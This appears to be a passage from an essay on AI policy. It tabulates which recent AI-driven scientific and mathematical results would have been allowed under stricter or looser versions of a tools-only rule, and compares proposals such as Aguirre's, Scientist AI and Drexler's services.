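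| Result | Single-task systems only | Plus models that only answer | Plus supervised search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, weather models, GNoME, imaging software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baricitinib for COVID-19, zasocitinib, rentosertib | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaTensor and AlphaDev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations | No | Mostly, if people found the papers and ran the programs | Mostly |
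| The algorithm for minimum spanning trees | No | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI's 372 mathematical results | No | Depends on what counts as an answer | Depends on what counts as an answer |
| The Navier–Stokes proof and the CRISPR-like enzyme system | No | No | Only on a loose reading |

Even the strictest version of a tools-only rule would have allowed every medical result with good evidence from trials in patients. This is weak support for the rule, because the projects behind those results began before capable general agents existed. The harm to medicine would come from future projects that the rule prevented, and we can't estimate that harm from past results.

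Mathematics would have lost the most. Under the strictest version of a tools-only rule, it would have kept AlphaTensor's methods but none of the famous proofs of 2026. FunSearch might still have found its cap sets if its developers had used a model trained only on code. Allowing supervised search would also have preserved AlphaEvolve's practical gains.

Aguirre's proposal is closest to the loosest version, since he would allow both oracles and combined systems under human oversight. Scientist AI, without the agentic extensions, would fit the version that allows systems only to answer questions. Drexler's services would go beyond all three versions, because they include agents with limited tasks. Each of these proposals would therefore permit more than the single-task systems in the record.

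The two looser versions also depend on how long a model may work before people step in. OpenAI says almost every one of its 372 results came from a single agent given a single prompt. A model that spends hours trying and abandoning approaches before it returns a proof has, in a sense, only answered a question. A rule that allowed such long runs would include most of those results, while one that required a short reply would exclude many of them.
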